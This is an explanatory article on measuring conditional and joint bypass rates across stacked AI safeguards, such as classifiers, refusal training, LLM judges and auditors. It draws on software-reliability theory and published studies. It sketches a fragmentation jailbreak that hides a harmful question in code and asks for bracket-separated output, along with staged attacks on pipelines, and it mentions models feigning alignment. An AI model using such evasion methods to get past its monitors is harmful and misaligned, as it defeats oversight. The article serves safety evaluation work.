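# Estimating conditional bypass rates between layers of an AI safeguard stack

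## What a conditional bypass rate is

An AI safeguard stack is a set of safeguards around one AI model, arranged so that a harmful request succeeds only if every safeguard lets it through. No single safeguard is reliable on its own, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to draw out answers that the developer wants to withhold. Developers build stacks in the hope that when a jailbreak evades one safeguard, another will stop it. Among the harmful inputs that get past one safeguard, the conditional bypass rate is the share that also get past another.

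The miss rates of individual safeguards don't determine how often an attack gets past all of them. Two safeguards that each miss one attack in twenty might together miss one in four hundred, if their misses are unrelated, or one in twenty, if they miss exactly the same attacks. A developer who wrongly assumes the misses are unrelated could underestimate the combined miss rate by a factor of twenty.

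Stacking safeguards is close to standard practice among the large developers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on its Astra model, describes trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model, and offline detection. Anthropic combines classifiers with access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Offline monitoring may lead to an account being closed later, but it can't withdraw an answer the user already has. A bypass rate for single requests therefore covers only the safeguards that can stop a request while it is under way.

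### One request, three layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted toxin, and the chatbot runs behind the safeguard stack that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built at Anthropic and described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The prompt goes first to an input classifier, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful requests. If the classifier flags the prompt, it goes no further. Otherwise it reaches the target model, the AI model that the safeguards protect. The target model has had refusal training, so it will often decline. If it answers, an output classifier scores the answer as it appears, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and cuts it off once the score crosses a threshold. The input classifier, the refusal training and the output classifier are each a layer of the stack.

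The plain version of the request has little chance of getting through, so attackers disguise it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits the question into fragments and scatters them through a computer program as the return values of harmless-looking functions. The attacker then tells the model to piece the question together and answer with a pair of brackets between adjacent characters. The input classifier receives what looks like code, and the output classifier receives letters separated by brackets.

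A bypass of a layer is a harmful input that the layer fails to stop. A breach is an attack that gets past all the safeguards under test and also draws a harmful answer from the target model. A count of bypasses will usually be higher than a count of breaches. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme, which paid outsiders bounties for breaking the system, on a version of the model with no safety training and no classifiers. Only about 16% drew a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. The other 84% failed even without safeguards because the attackers had distorted their questions so much to evade the classifiers that the answers were of little use. Disguising a request also makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two fragmentation attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

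A bypass rate depends on what counts as failing to stop an action. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that vet the actions an AI agent proposes to take, such as deleting a database. One of them, a language model acting as a judge, often answered "review", meaning that a human should look at the action. The judge missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if a review counts as a stop, and 9.8% if it counts as a miss.

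### A worked example

For example, a tester might run 1,000 harmful inputs through two layers, A and B, sending every input to B even if A stopped it. Layer A misses 50 inputs, layer B misses 40, and 20 get past both.

| | B misses | B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **A stops** | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The 50 inputs in the top row are A's bypass set, the test inputs that A fails to stop. The 40 inputs in the left-hand column are B's bypass set. A single-layer bypass rate is the share of all test inputs that get past that layer, which is 5% for A and 4% for B. The joint bypass rate is the share that get past both layers, which is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

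The conditional bypass rate of B given A uses the same 20 inputs but divides by 50 instead of 1,000. It comes to 40%.

So B misses 4% of all inputs and 40% of those that A lets through. If A runs before B in the deployed product, the 40% is the relevant rate, because B never receives the inputs that A has stopped. B misses only 20 of those 950 inputs (about 2%), which is why its overall miss rate is so low.

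The rate also depends on which layer it is conditioned on. For A given B, it is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Anyone who quotes a conditional bypass rate has to name that layer, although the joint rate is the same either way.

If the two layers failed independently, the joint rate would be the product of the single-layer rates: 5% of 4% is 0.2%, or 2 inputs in 1,000. This figure is the independence product. The test found 20. Dividing the measured joint rate by the independence product gives the dependence ratio, here 10. A ratio of 1 means no dependence, and a ratio below 1 means that the layers cover for each other better than chance would have them do. Unlike the conditional rate, the dependence ratio is the same in both directions, since 40% is ten times 4% and 50% is ten times 5%. (Correlation coefficients such as phi express the same overlap on another scale.)

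Yang found similar numbers after running several safeguards on the same 560 actions, all of which should have been blocked. Two language-model judges missed 59 each, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 6 of the same actions. They both missed 29, so the conditional rate was 49% and the dependence ratio was about 4.7. Yang also paired one of these judges with a layer of fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4% of the actions. Both layers missed 7 of the same actions, compared with about 8 expected under independence.

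### The chain rule

Write P(A) for layer A's single-layer bypass rate and P(B|A) for the conditional bypass rate of B given A. For three layers, the joint bypass rate is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This formula is always exact, however strongly the layers depend on one another, because the intermediate counts cancel. Suppose a third layer, C, misses 5 of the 20 inputs that got past both A and B. The formula then gives 50/1,000 × 20/50 × 5/20 = 5/1,000, which is the number of inputs that got past all three layers divided by the number tested.

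Multiplying the single-layer rates, P(A) × P(B) × P(C), gives the correct joint bypass rate when P(B|A) equals P(B) and P(C|A and B) equals P(C). If C alone misses 3% of the test, that product predicts 0.06 joint misses per 1,000 inputs, but the true count is 5. The prediction is too low by a factor of 83 with three layers, compared with 10 with two, so adding a layer can increase the error. P(C|A and B) must be measured on the 20 inputs that got past both A and B, rather than on the 50 that got past A.

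The chain rule lets us estimate conditional bypass rates from Sharma and colleagues' red-team sample. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against the bare model, about 14% once the model had refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with the output classifier as well. Dividing each figure by the one before it gives the conditional rates. Refusal training let through about 88% of the attacks that worked on the bare model, the input classifier let through about 14% of those, and the output classifier let through about 25% of the rest. These rates are rough because the published figures are rounded and the division assumes that any attack that succeeded against a stack would also have succeeded against it with fewer layers.

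The four figures are not enough to calculate a dependence ratio, because they don't include the output classifier's single-layer rate. Its 25% might be far above that rate or close to it. OpenAI's account of Astra includes a single-layer rate but no conditional rate. The model refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, so refusal training has a single-layer bypass rate of 8.5%, but OpenAI does not report how many of the requests in that 8.5% the classifiers would also have missed.

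The rule also applies to several layers treated as one. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the first-generation input and output classifiers added. As a single layer, the two classifiers have a conditional bypass rate of about 5% given that refusal training has failed.

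### What the single-layer rates can and cannot settle

Often the single-layer rates are all there is. They still fence in the joint rate, whatever the dependence:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

The upper limit holds because any input that gets past both layers must be in both bypass sets, so the number of such inputs can't exceed the size of the smaller set, which is 40 in the worked example. The lower limit is zero here because bypass sets of 50 and 40 can fit into 1,000 inputs without overlapping. The joint rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 4%, and the independence product, 0.2%, is very near the bottom of that range.

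The lower limit rises above zero only when the two single-layer rates add up to more than 100%, so at least one layer must miss more than half of the test prompts. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) scored seven safeguards on the same 800 adversarial prompts. The breach rate was 73.5% with only a filter for improbable text and 71.3% with only a system prompt that nudges the model towards refusing. These rates add up to 144.8%, so at least 44.8% of the prompts must succeed in both tests.

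The upper limit also caps the dependence ratio at 1 divided by the larger single-layer rate. The cap is 20 for A and B and about 9.5 for Yang's two judges, which makes ratios hard to compare between pairs. The judges' ratio is 4.7 and the worked example's is 10, yet the judges have the higher conditional rate, 49% against 40%.

Positive dependence reduces the value of a second layer by an amount that depends on the case, but it does not by itself make the layer worthless. Alotaibi and Ahmed write the gain from adding B behind A as P(A) × (1 − P(B|A)), which is positive as long as B stops anything that A lets through. In the example, B stops 30 of A's 50 misses, compared with the 48 it would stop if the layers were independent. Even with the greatest possible overlap, where A also misses all 40 of B's misses, B would still stop 10. Adding A behind B would then gain nothing, which again shows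 the asymmetry of the conditional rate.

The arithmetic assumes that each layer can block a request by itself, which isn't true of some pairs of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a cascade, in which a first classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, roughly a tenth of traffic, to a stronger classifier that makes the decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar arrangement against cyber misuse, with a probe that reads the model's internal activations as the first stage. An attacker needs to fool only one of the two stages, so a cascade counts as one layer when calculating a bypass rate. If A and B formed a simple cascade, the 50 inputs that A never escalates would get through along with the 20 that A escalates and B clears, for a total of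 70 instead of 20.

### Rates belong to a set of inputs

A layer's bypass rate is defined only for a particular set of inputs, as are joint and conditional bypass rates.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts ending in a machine-optimised string of characters, but none of 100 prompts that a search had put together from fluent sentences. On the machine-optimised prompts, the next layer's conditional rate given the filter is undefined, because there are no bypasses to divide by. On the fluent prompts, every prompt bypasses the filter, so the next layer's conditional rate equals its single-layer rate.

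A bypass rate can change with the inputs even without an attacker. Yang's text-matching rules missed about 6% of harmful actions in two collections of cases and 52.9% in a third, which covered cloud identity, databases and other areas the rules had not been written for. An attacker who adapts to the stack supplies a different set of inputs again, one less favorable to the defender.

The mix of easy and hard inputs also affects some rates more than others. Removing 500 of the inputs that both A and B stopped doubles the single-layer rates to 10% and 8% and the joint rate to 4%, and halves the dependence ratio from 10 to 5, even though neither layer has changed. The conditional rate stays at 40% because it counts only inputs that A missed. That is a reason to report it, although a different selection of A's misses can still change it.

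Both layers also have to judge the same inputs. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a tester who attacks A with one set of prompts and B with another learns whether the same harmful requests can get past each layer in some wording. This doesn't show whether any single prompt gets past both, which is what the two-by-two table records.

### Three ways to judge a stack

One way to estimate the breach rate of a whole stack is to multiply the single-layer rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this to compute how many attacks remain after each added layer, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) does it to get a combined failure rate of one in ten billion from layers that each fail one time in ten. Another way is to model how the layers fail together, by measuring how much their failures overlap on shared inputs and calculating the joint rate from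 that. The third, which Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend, is to attack the whole stack as deployed and count the share of attacks that succeed, called the assembled-stack breach rate, instead of calculating a figure from parts.

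## The case for multiplying per-layer rates

Multiplying the single-layer rates is the easiest way to estimate a stack's bypass rate. It takes one number per layer, which developers often publish. A company choosing three of ten available filters can look up ten bypass rates instead of testing 120 possible stacks. Multiplication also gives estimates of failure rates that are too low to observe. A few hundred harmful prompts can show that a layer misses about one in ten, but a tester would need tens of billions of prompts to observe even a few failures of a stack that fails one time in ten billion.

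The main reason to expect the product to be roughly right is that the layers check different things. A rule filter looks for strings of characters, a classifier classifies prompts by meaning, a probe uses the target model's internal activations, and an output filter checks only the answer. An attacker who replaces banned words to get past the rule filter keeps the prompt's meaning the same, so the classifier should catch the prompt about as often as usual.

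Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, recommend stacking defences because the mistakes of different defences are "likely to be uncorrelated". They borrow the Swiss cheese model from accident research, which pictures each safeguard as a slice with holes in it, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. They give no measurement of the correlation, and they note that few earlier studies had proposed layered defences for language models. Some later evidence supports them. When Yang paired text-matching rules with a language-model judge, the combined result was within about one case of the product of their separate rates.

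### Low failure rates from unreliable parts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers still succeed at a high rate, even though developers have made their models more robust. Since no single safeguard is reliable, achieving a very low failure rate would require combining several.

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai give the arithmetic in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a 1% chance of disaster. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 are individually worse, but if they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, a hundred million times lower than with the single technique.

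The ten techniques can beat the single one without being fully independent. By the chain rule, they do so as long as the other nine all fail together in fewer than one in ten of the cases where the first has failed. This requirement is weak, which is a good reason to stack safeguards even if their failures are clearly related.

The figure of one in ten billion requires much stronger assumptions. If a shared weakness defeats all ten techniques in one case out of a hundred, the joint failure rate is at least 1%, even if the techniques are otherwise independent. That is no better than the single technique. Dung and Mai also consider the extreme case in which all ten always fail together. The joint rate is then 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

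They also think shared failures are common. They compared seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback and debate between AI systems, against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. They tentatively concluded that many of these failure modes apply to several techniques at once, although the techniques also differ notably. They therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique that is more likely to fail but fails under different conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and covers ways of training or designing a safe model, so it doesn't provide a bypass rate for the filters around a chatbot.

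### Multiplying attack by attack

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Narayana Darapaneni and colleagues multiply per-layer rates more carefully than most, giving each layer a separate rate for each type of attack and stating that the rates are illustrative. For a direct injection, where the user tells the model to ignore its instructions, they suppose that the model refuses 60% of attempts, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The share that gets through is 40% × 30% × 50%, or 6%.

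An indirect injection hides the instruction in a document that the model retrieves. The input classifier never reads that document, so adding the classifier only lowers the success rate from 80% to 76%. An output filter lowers it to 42%. A quarantined model, which reads untrusted documents but has no permission to act on them, gives the largest improvement and cuts the rate to 4.2%. Attempts to retrieve documents that the user isn't allowed to see get past every classifier, and only access control on the documents stops them.

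Darapaneni and colleagues list several ways in which the layers could fail together. For example, a judge built on the same model family as the target model may fail on the same input, and two classifiers may both be unable to parse Telugu written in another script. They still call the product the right starting point because it shows which attacks have only one control and which have none. This seems a sound use of the product, and better supported than the 6% figure, because a layer that can't detect an attack contributes nothing against it, whether or not the other layers are independent.

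### CivicShield's calculation

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposal for a seven-layer stack around government chatbots, makes the most ambitious case for multiplying per-layer rates. Patil multiplies the bypass rates of the four layers that face a crescendo attack, which opens with harmless questions and escalates over many turns. Patil first estimated these rates from the literature, then simulated simplified versions of three of the layers on 40 crescendo attacks.

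| Layer | Assumed bypass rate | Rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic firewall, which compares the meaning of messages with known attacks | 30% | 25% |
| State machine, which keeps a running risk score | 15% | 0% |
| Anomaly detector, which looks for unusual conversations | 20% | 2.5% |
| Human review | 5% | not simulated |

The product of the assumed rates is 0.045%. The simulated rates are even lower, but Patil wrote the 40 attacks and did not adapt them to the stack. None of the attacks got past all the simulated layers, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%.

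The 5% for human review is the weakest input. Patil justifies it by saying that reviewers catch most flagged cases, but the state machine and the anomaly detector largely decide which conversations a reviewer sees. An attack that gets past both probably won't reach a human, so the conditional bypass rate of human review may be close to 100%. Leaving human review out raises the product to 0.9%, twenty times Patil's figure.

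Patil accepts that the first three layers all depend on understanding language and might fail together. To allow for this, Patil moves the estimate from the product towards the bypass rate of the worst layer, using a correlation factor ρ between 0 and 1:

combined rate = (product)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's rate)^ρ

| ρ | Patil's combined rate | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
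| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The published figures are two to three times what the formula gives when the worst layer misses 30%, so they are at least cautious. But 8.2% is impossible on Patil's own inputs, because a joint bypass rate can't exceed the lowest single-layer rate, which is 5%. Patil describes the formula as a heuristic, has no measurement of ρ, and calls for one. The estimate changes by a factor of about 180 between the top and bottom of the table, so it depends mostly on ρ, which nobody has measured.

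Patil introduces "feature overlap" to argue that the correlation is low. Each layer turns an input into a set of features, such as character patterns or a risk score over time. The overlap between two layers is the mutual information between their features (how much can be learned about one layer's features from the other's) divided by the smaller of the two layers' entropies (how much information each set of features carries). It ranges from 0, when the features share no information, to 1, when one layer's features fully determine the other's. Patil proposes that the correlation between two layers' failures is at most their overlap plus a small allowance for attacks that work on any mechanism. CivicShield's layers come from fields as different as network security and immunology, so their overlap should be small and the product of their bypass rates nearly right.

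Patil puts the overlap between layers from different fields at 0.05 to 0.15 but does not measure it. The derivation in the appendix also limits the correlation to the square root of the overlap rather than the overlap itself, so the upper limit is 0.22 to 0.39.

Even the weaker limit doesn't hold in general. Suppose two layers each extract 100 unrelated yes-or-no features from an input, each equally likely to be yes or no, and have just one feature in common, so their overlap is 1%. If both layers base their decision on that one feature, they miss exactly the same inputs. This is possible because the overlap counts every feature the layers extract, including those that don't affect their decisions.

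Patil's formula for correcting the product has a similar problem. Even when every pair of layers has an overlap of 1, it raises the combined rate from 0.045% to only about 0.1%. Four layers with these bypass rates could let through as much as 5%.

### When the product is right, and when it is pessimistic

Multiplying the per-layer bypass rates gives the correct bypass rate for the whole stack if the layers fail independently on the harmful inputs that attackers will send, and if each layer's rate is measured on those inputs.

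Published rates rarely meet the second condition. Patil lists detection rates of 76% for Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, and 95.6% for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but warns that the figures come from different tests. Multiplying the miss rates gives about 1%, but that figure doesn't describe any particular set of prompts.

Patil's comparison with single defences also mixes results from different attackers. Patil presents 8.2% as a large improvement on the success rates of over 90% that adaptive attackers have achieved against single defences. If an adaptive attacker could get past each of the four layers 90% of the time, multiplying the four rates would give 66%.

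The joint rate can also be lower than the product, which Patil treats as its minimum, if layers specialise in each other's misses. In the earlier example, the product predicted 2 joint misses for layers A and B. Training B on A's misses might reduce the actual number to 1 or 0 without changing how many inputs B misses overall. Some real layers have this kind of role. Patil cites a finding that decoding disguised text before filtering it caught 14% of the encoding attacks that got past deeper defences. Yang also found a few pairs of rules and judges with joint rates slightly below the product.

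### Different mechanisms can miss the same inputs

The main objection to multiplying is that layers with different mechanisms can still miss the same inputs, so a difference in mechanism doesn't establish independence. Alotaibi and Ahmed criticise Verma and colleagues, and others who combine defences, for inferring independence from apparent differences in mechanism without estimating it.

In Patil's simulation, for example, the semantic firewall takes its design from network security and the anomaly detector from the immune system, but five of the detector's six features come from the firewall's scores or from the same numerical representations of the messages. Patil ran both on 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The firewall missed about 121 of them. The detector caught 70 requests overall, so if the layers were independent it should have caught about 20 of those 121,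 but it caught one. Its conditional bypass rate given a firewall miss was therefore 99%, compared with a single-layer rate of 83%.

This is a hard test for the detector, because the HarmBench requests are single messages and Patil designed the detector for long conversations. Someone who favours multiplication could also object that these two layers were too similar, and a filter on characters and a probe on activations might do better. But a request can be hard for layers that share no features, for instance because it describes something harmful in innocent-sounding terms, and the theory of coincident failure shows that this is enough to make separately built layers fail together. Attackers also look for such inputs on purpose. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) targeted the stages of layered pipelines in turn and broke through pipelines that an ordinary attack had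 never breached.

Engineers in other fields treat diversity the same way. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, allows multiplication only where barriers fail independently under the conditions being considered. It says that diversity supports independence but does not guarantee it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed still recommend measuring single-layer rates, because they are easy to measure and show which layers have any effect, but they advise against combining them into an estimate for the stack. Multiplying the rates requires running every layer on the same inputs, so a tester who has kept the results can count how many inputs got past all the layers. Multiplication helps only when these joint misses are too rare to count, and then the tester cannot check the answer.

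## The case for modelling how layers fail together

Some researchers treat dependence between safeguards as the normal case and include a separate term for it in their formula. Their mathematics comes from software engineering. From the 1970s, engineers tried to make critical programs more reliable through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Forecasts of its reliability came from multiplying the versions' failure rates together. In the 1980s, both theory and experiment contradicted those forecasts.

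### Why separately built layers fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that separately written programs tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Their argument applies equally to safeguards.

Let d(x) be the difficulty of an input x, meaning the probability that x gets past a layer picked at random from all the layers that developers might have built for the same job. Suppose two teams each build such a layer without any contact. Each layer misses x with probability d(x), and because the teams worked separately, both layers miss it with probability d(x) × d(x). Averaging over all the inputs that arrive gives

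single-layer bypass rate = E[d]

joint bypass rate = E[d²] = E[d]² + Var(d)

where E is the average over inputs and Var(d), the variance, measures how unevenly difficulty is spread. The term E[d]² is the independence product, so the variance is exactly the amount by which the product is too low. It is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and pointed out that anyone who multiplies failure rates is implicitly assuming it.

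Two layers can fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams that built them share no code, data or ideas. This happens because of shared difficulty, meaning that some inputs are hard for every layer. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails in 26% of tosses, rather than the 25% that independence predicts, even though neither coin affects the other.

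The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose 90% of harmful inputs are easy to stop (d = 0.01) and the other 10% are hard (d = 0.5).

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer bypass rate | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 | 5.9% |
| Independence product | 5.9% × 5.9% | 0.35% |
| Joint bypass rate | 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² | 2.5% |
| Conditional bypass rate | 2.5% ÷ 5.9% | 43% |

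The conditional rate is high because the first layer removes most of the easy inputs. Hard inputs make up only 10% of what is sent but about 85% of what gets past the first layer, and the second layer misses half of them. Almost everything that reaches a third layer is hard, so its conditional rate is about 50%. The three layers together let through 1.25% of inputs, about sixty times the rate expected if they failed independently.

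Multiplying failure rates can badly underestimate how often programs fail together, even when no input is difficult for most programs. Eckhardt and Lee, who had no data on real programs, made up a distribution in which 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. The average program then fails on about 1 input in 5,000. Two programs would both fail on about 6 inputs in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if their failures were independent. They also calculated that a majority vote would need five programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but seventeen under their distribution.

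Some findings about majority voting among program versions don't carry over to a safeguard stack. A vote fails when more than half the versions fail, so if some inputs defeat most versions, adding more can make the system less reliable. An attack on a stack has to get past every layer, so adding a layer can't raise the joint bypass rate.

The formula also describes an average over all the pairs of layers that might have been built. Eckhardt and Lee acknowledge that two particular layers could have no misses in common. A developer with a finished stack has one particular pair, so the theory gives a strong reason to expect overlap but can't replace measuring it.

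### Layers that differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee draw both layers from the same population, as if two teams had received the same brief. A text-matching filter and a language-model classifier come from very different populations, and an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this case. If each method of building a layer has its own difficulty function, the joint bypass rate becomes

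E[d_A × d_B] = E[d_A] × E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B)

The covariance is positive if the inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two deliberately different layers can fail together less often than independent layers would.

For example, suppose a tenth of the inputs are hard for layer A and a tenth are hard for layer B, with the same difficulties as before. If the two tenths don't overlap, the joint rate is 0.11%, less than a third of the independence product. If they are the same tenth, the joint rate goes back to 2.5%, which is Eckhardt and Lee's result and the worst case for two layers with this spread of difficulty. The product is exactly right if one in ten of A's hard inputs is also hard for B, which is the overlap expected by chance.

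The argument for multiplying therefore depends less on whether two mechanisms look different than on whether the inputs that are hard for one are also hard for the other. The covariance must have been close to zero for Yang's text-matching rules and language-model judge, and large and positive for Yang's two judges.

Developers can also change the covariance after building the layers. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. The same could happen to two classifiers if a developer keeps retraining both on the same successful jailbreaks. Each would miss fewer attacks, but the attacks they still missed might overlap more.

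### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

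They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Individually, the students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they had failed independently at their measured rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

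The overlap varied so much between pairs that an average over all of them would have been a poor guide to some of them. One Irvine program failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall, but it failed on all 323 cases where one Virginia program failed, a conditional failure rate of 100%. Another pair, also split between the two universities, failed together 15 times, when about 11 would be expected if their failures were independent.

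Some of the overlap came from people making the same mistake. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 were among the 231. But sharing a mistake didn't always make programs fail on many of the same cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds its numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times as a result, but this fault made more than one program fail on only eight cases.

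In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, though Knight and Leveson also offered others. Perhaps testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

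In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are completely different. Many of the joint failures in their own experiment had happened this way. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested its programs for independence. They also defended the quality of their own programs, which failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in the one earlier UCLA study for which they could find a figure, although they acknowledged that its inputs may have been unusually hard.

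A NASA-led project, later published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, then repeated the test with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, worked on the project, which used a development method close to the one UCLA recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, this team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

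Knight and Leveson argued more convincingly than their critics about independence. A stricter process might still have reduced the overlap, as the critics claimed, but nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to find out. Knight and Leveson also warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Neither experiment showed that redundancy was useless. Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs cut the average failure rate roughly seventeenfold, from 0.07% to 0.004%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

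### Common causes and the floor on stacking

Sometimes one event or weakness defeats several layers, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. If a developer builds two classifiers on the same language model, a disguised input that the model can't read may get past both. Layers built on different models can also fail together if they depend on the same information. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, discuss groups of AI reviewers that must approve an action, such as shutting down a database. Three different models that all read the same corrupted monitoring data provide only one independent source of evidence.

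The common-shock model is the simplest way to include such causes. With probability g, a common cause defeats every layer at once. Otherwise, the layers fail independently at their residual rates, written q₁, q₂ and so on:

joint bypass rate = g + (1 − g) × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If g is 0.5% and every layer has a residual rate of 5%, each layer has a single-layer bypass rate of about 5.5%, because the common cause adds to what the layer would miss anyway.

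| Layers | Joint bypass rate | Independence product | Conditional rate of the last layer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 5.5% | |
| 2 | 0.75% | 0.30% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.51% | 0.016% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.50% | 0.0009% | 98% |

Adding more layers cannot bring the joint bypass rate below 0.5%. By the fourth layer, nearly everything that gets through is due to the common cause, and the new layer stops almost none of it. The estimate that assumes independence, which multiplies the layers' individual bypass rates, keeps falling as though each layer were as useful as the last.

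Engineers often describe the common cause by its beta factor, the share of one layer's failures that the common cause accounts for. Here the beta factor is 0.5% divided by 5.5%, or about 0.09. Even this small beta factor makes the joint rate of four layers more than 500 times the independence product.

The common-shock model is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's in which a fraction g of inputs have a difficulty of 1 and all the others have a difficulty of q. The floor exists because the inputs with a difficulty of 1 defeat every layer. There was no floor in the earlier example because the hard inputs had a difficulty of 0.5, so each extra layer roughly halved the joint rate. Reliability engineers have models for this situation too. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, work with several, including the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock causes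 each component to fail with some probability below 1.

### Two applications to AI

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a design for controlling powerful generative AI models that uses several detectors to look for catastrophic misuse. It uses the common-shock formula as an upper limit on how often all the detectors miss. Guaranteeing a target rate δ under this limit requires g to be no higher than δ and the product of the residual rates to be no higher than (δ − g)/(1 − g).

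With g at 0.5%, a developer could guarantee a joint rate below 1% using two detectors with residual rates of 7% each. To guarantee 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce g itself, however good the detectors were. Eslamimehr treats this limit as the formal argument for using different vendors and training data. The floor in *SAGE* limits what a developer can prove, but the true joint rate could be lower than g if the common cause defeats only some of the detectors.

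*SAGE* also includes an exact formula for two layers, using the correlation between their misses, phi:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + phi × √[P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))]

In the example with easy and hard inputs, phi is 0.39, and the formula gives the joint rate of 2.5%. Calculating phi requires the same shared test that measures the joint rate directly, so the formula is mainly useful for trying out values of phi when there are no shared test results.

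Eslamimehr describes g as a measured input that developers should estimate from red-team exercises before they release a model, but gives no value for it. The experiment in *SAGE* could not have produced one, because it sent 84 test cases to each of ten models and scored their answers. It did not run a stack of detectors.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, do put numbers into the model. They propose a way to grade how independent an AI auditor is from the AI agent it checks. They calculate how often the auditor will miss a fault that the agent has already missed, which is a conditional bypass rate, though they don't call it that. They assume that the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, and choose a beta factor based on what the two have in common.

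| What agent and auditor share | Beta factor | Source of the value | Auditor also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family, tools and hosting | 0.90 | Chosen by Ghanem and Al-Bander | 90% |
| Some tools or hosting, but not the model version | 0.70 | Chosen by Ghanem and Al-Bander | 71% |
| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | Worked back from a panel of AI judges | 49% |
| No trained component, with fixed rules for key checks | 0.05 | Top of a range used for electronics | 14% |

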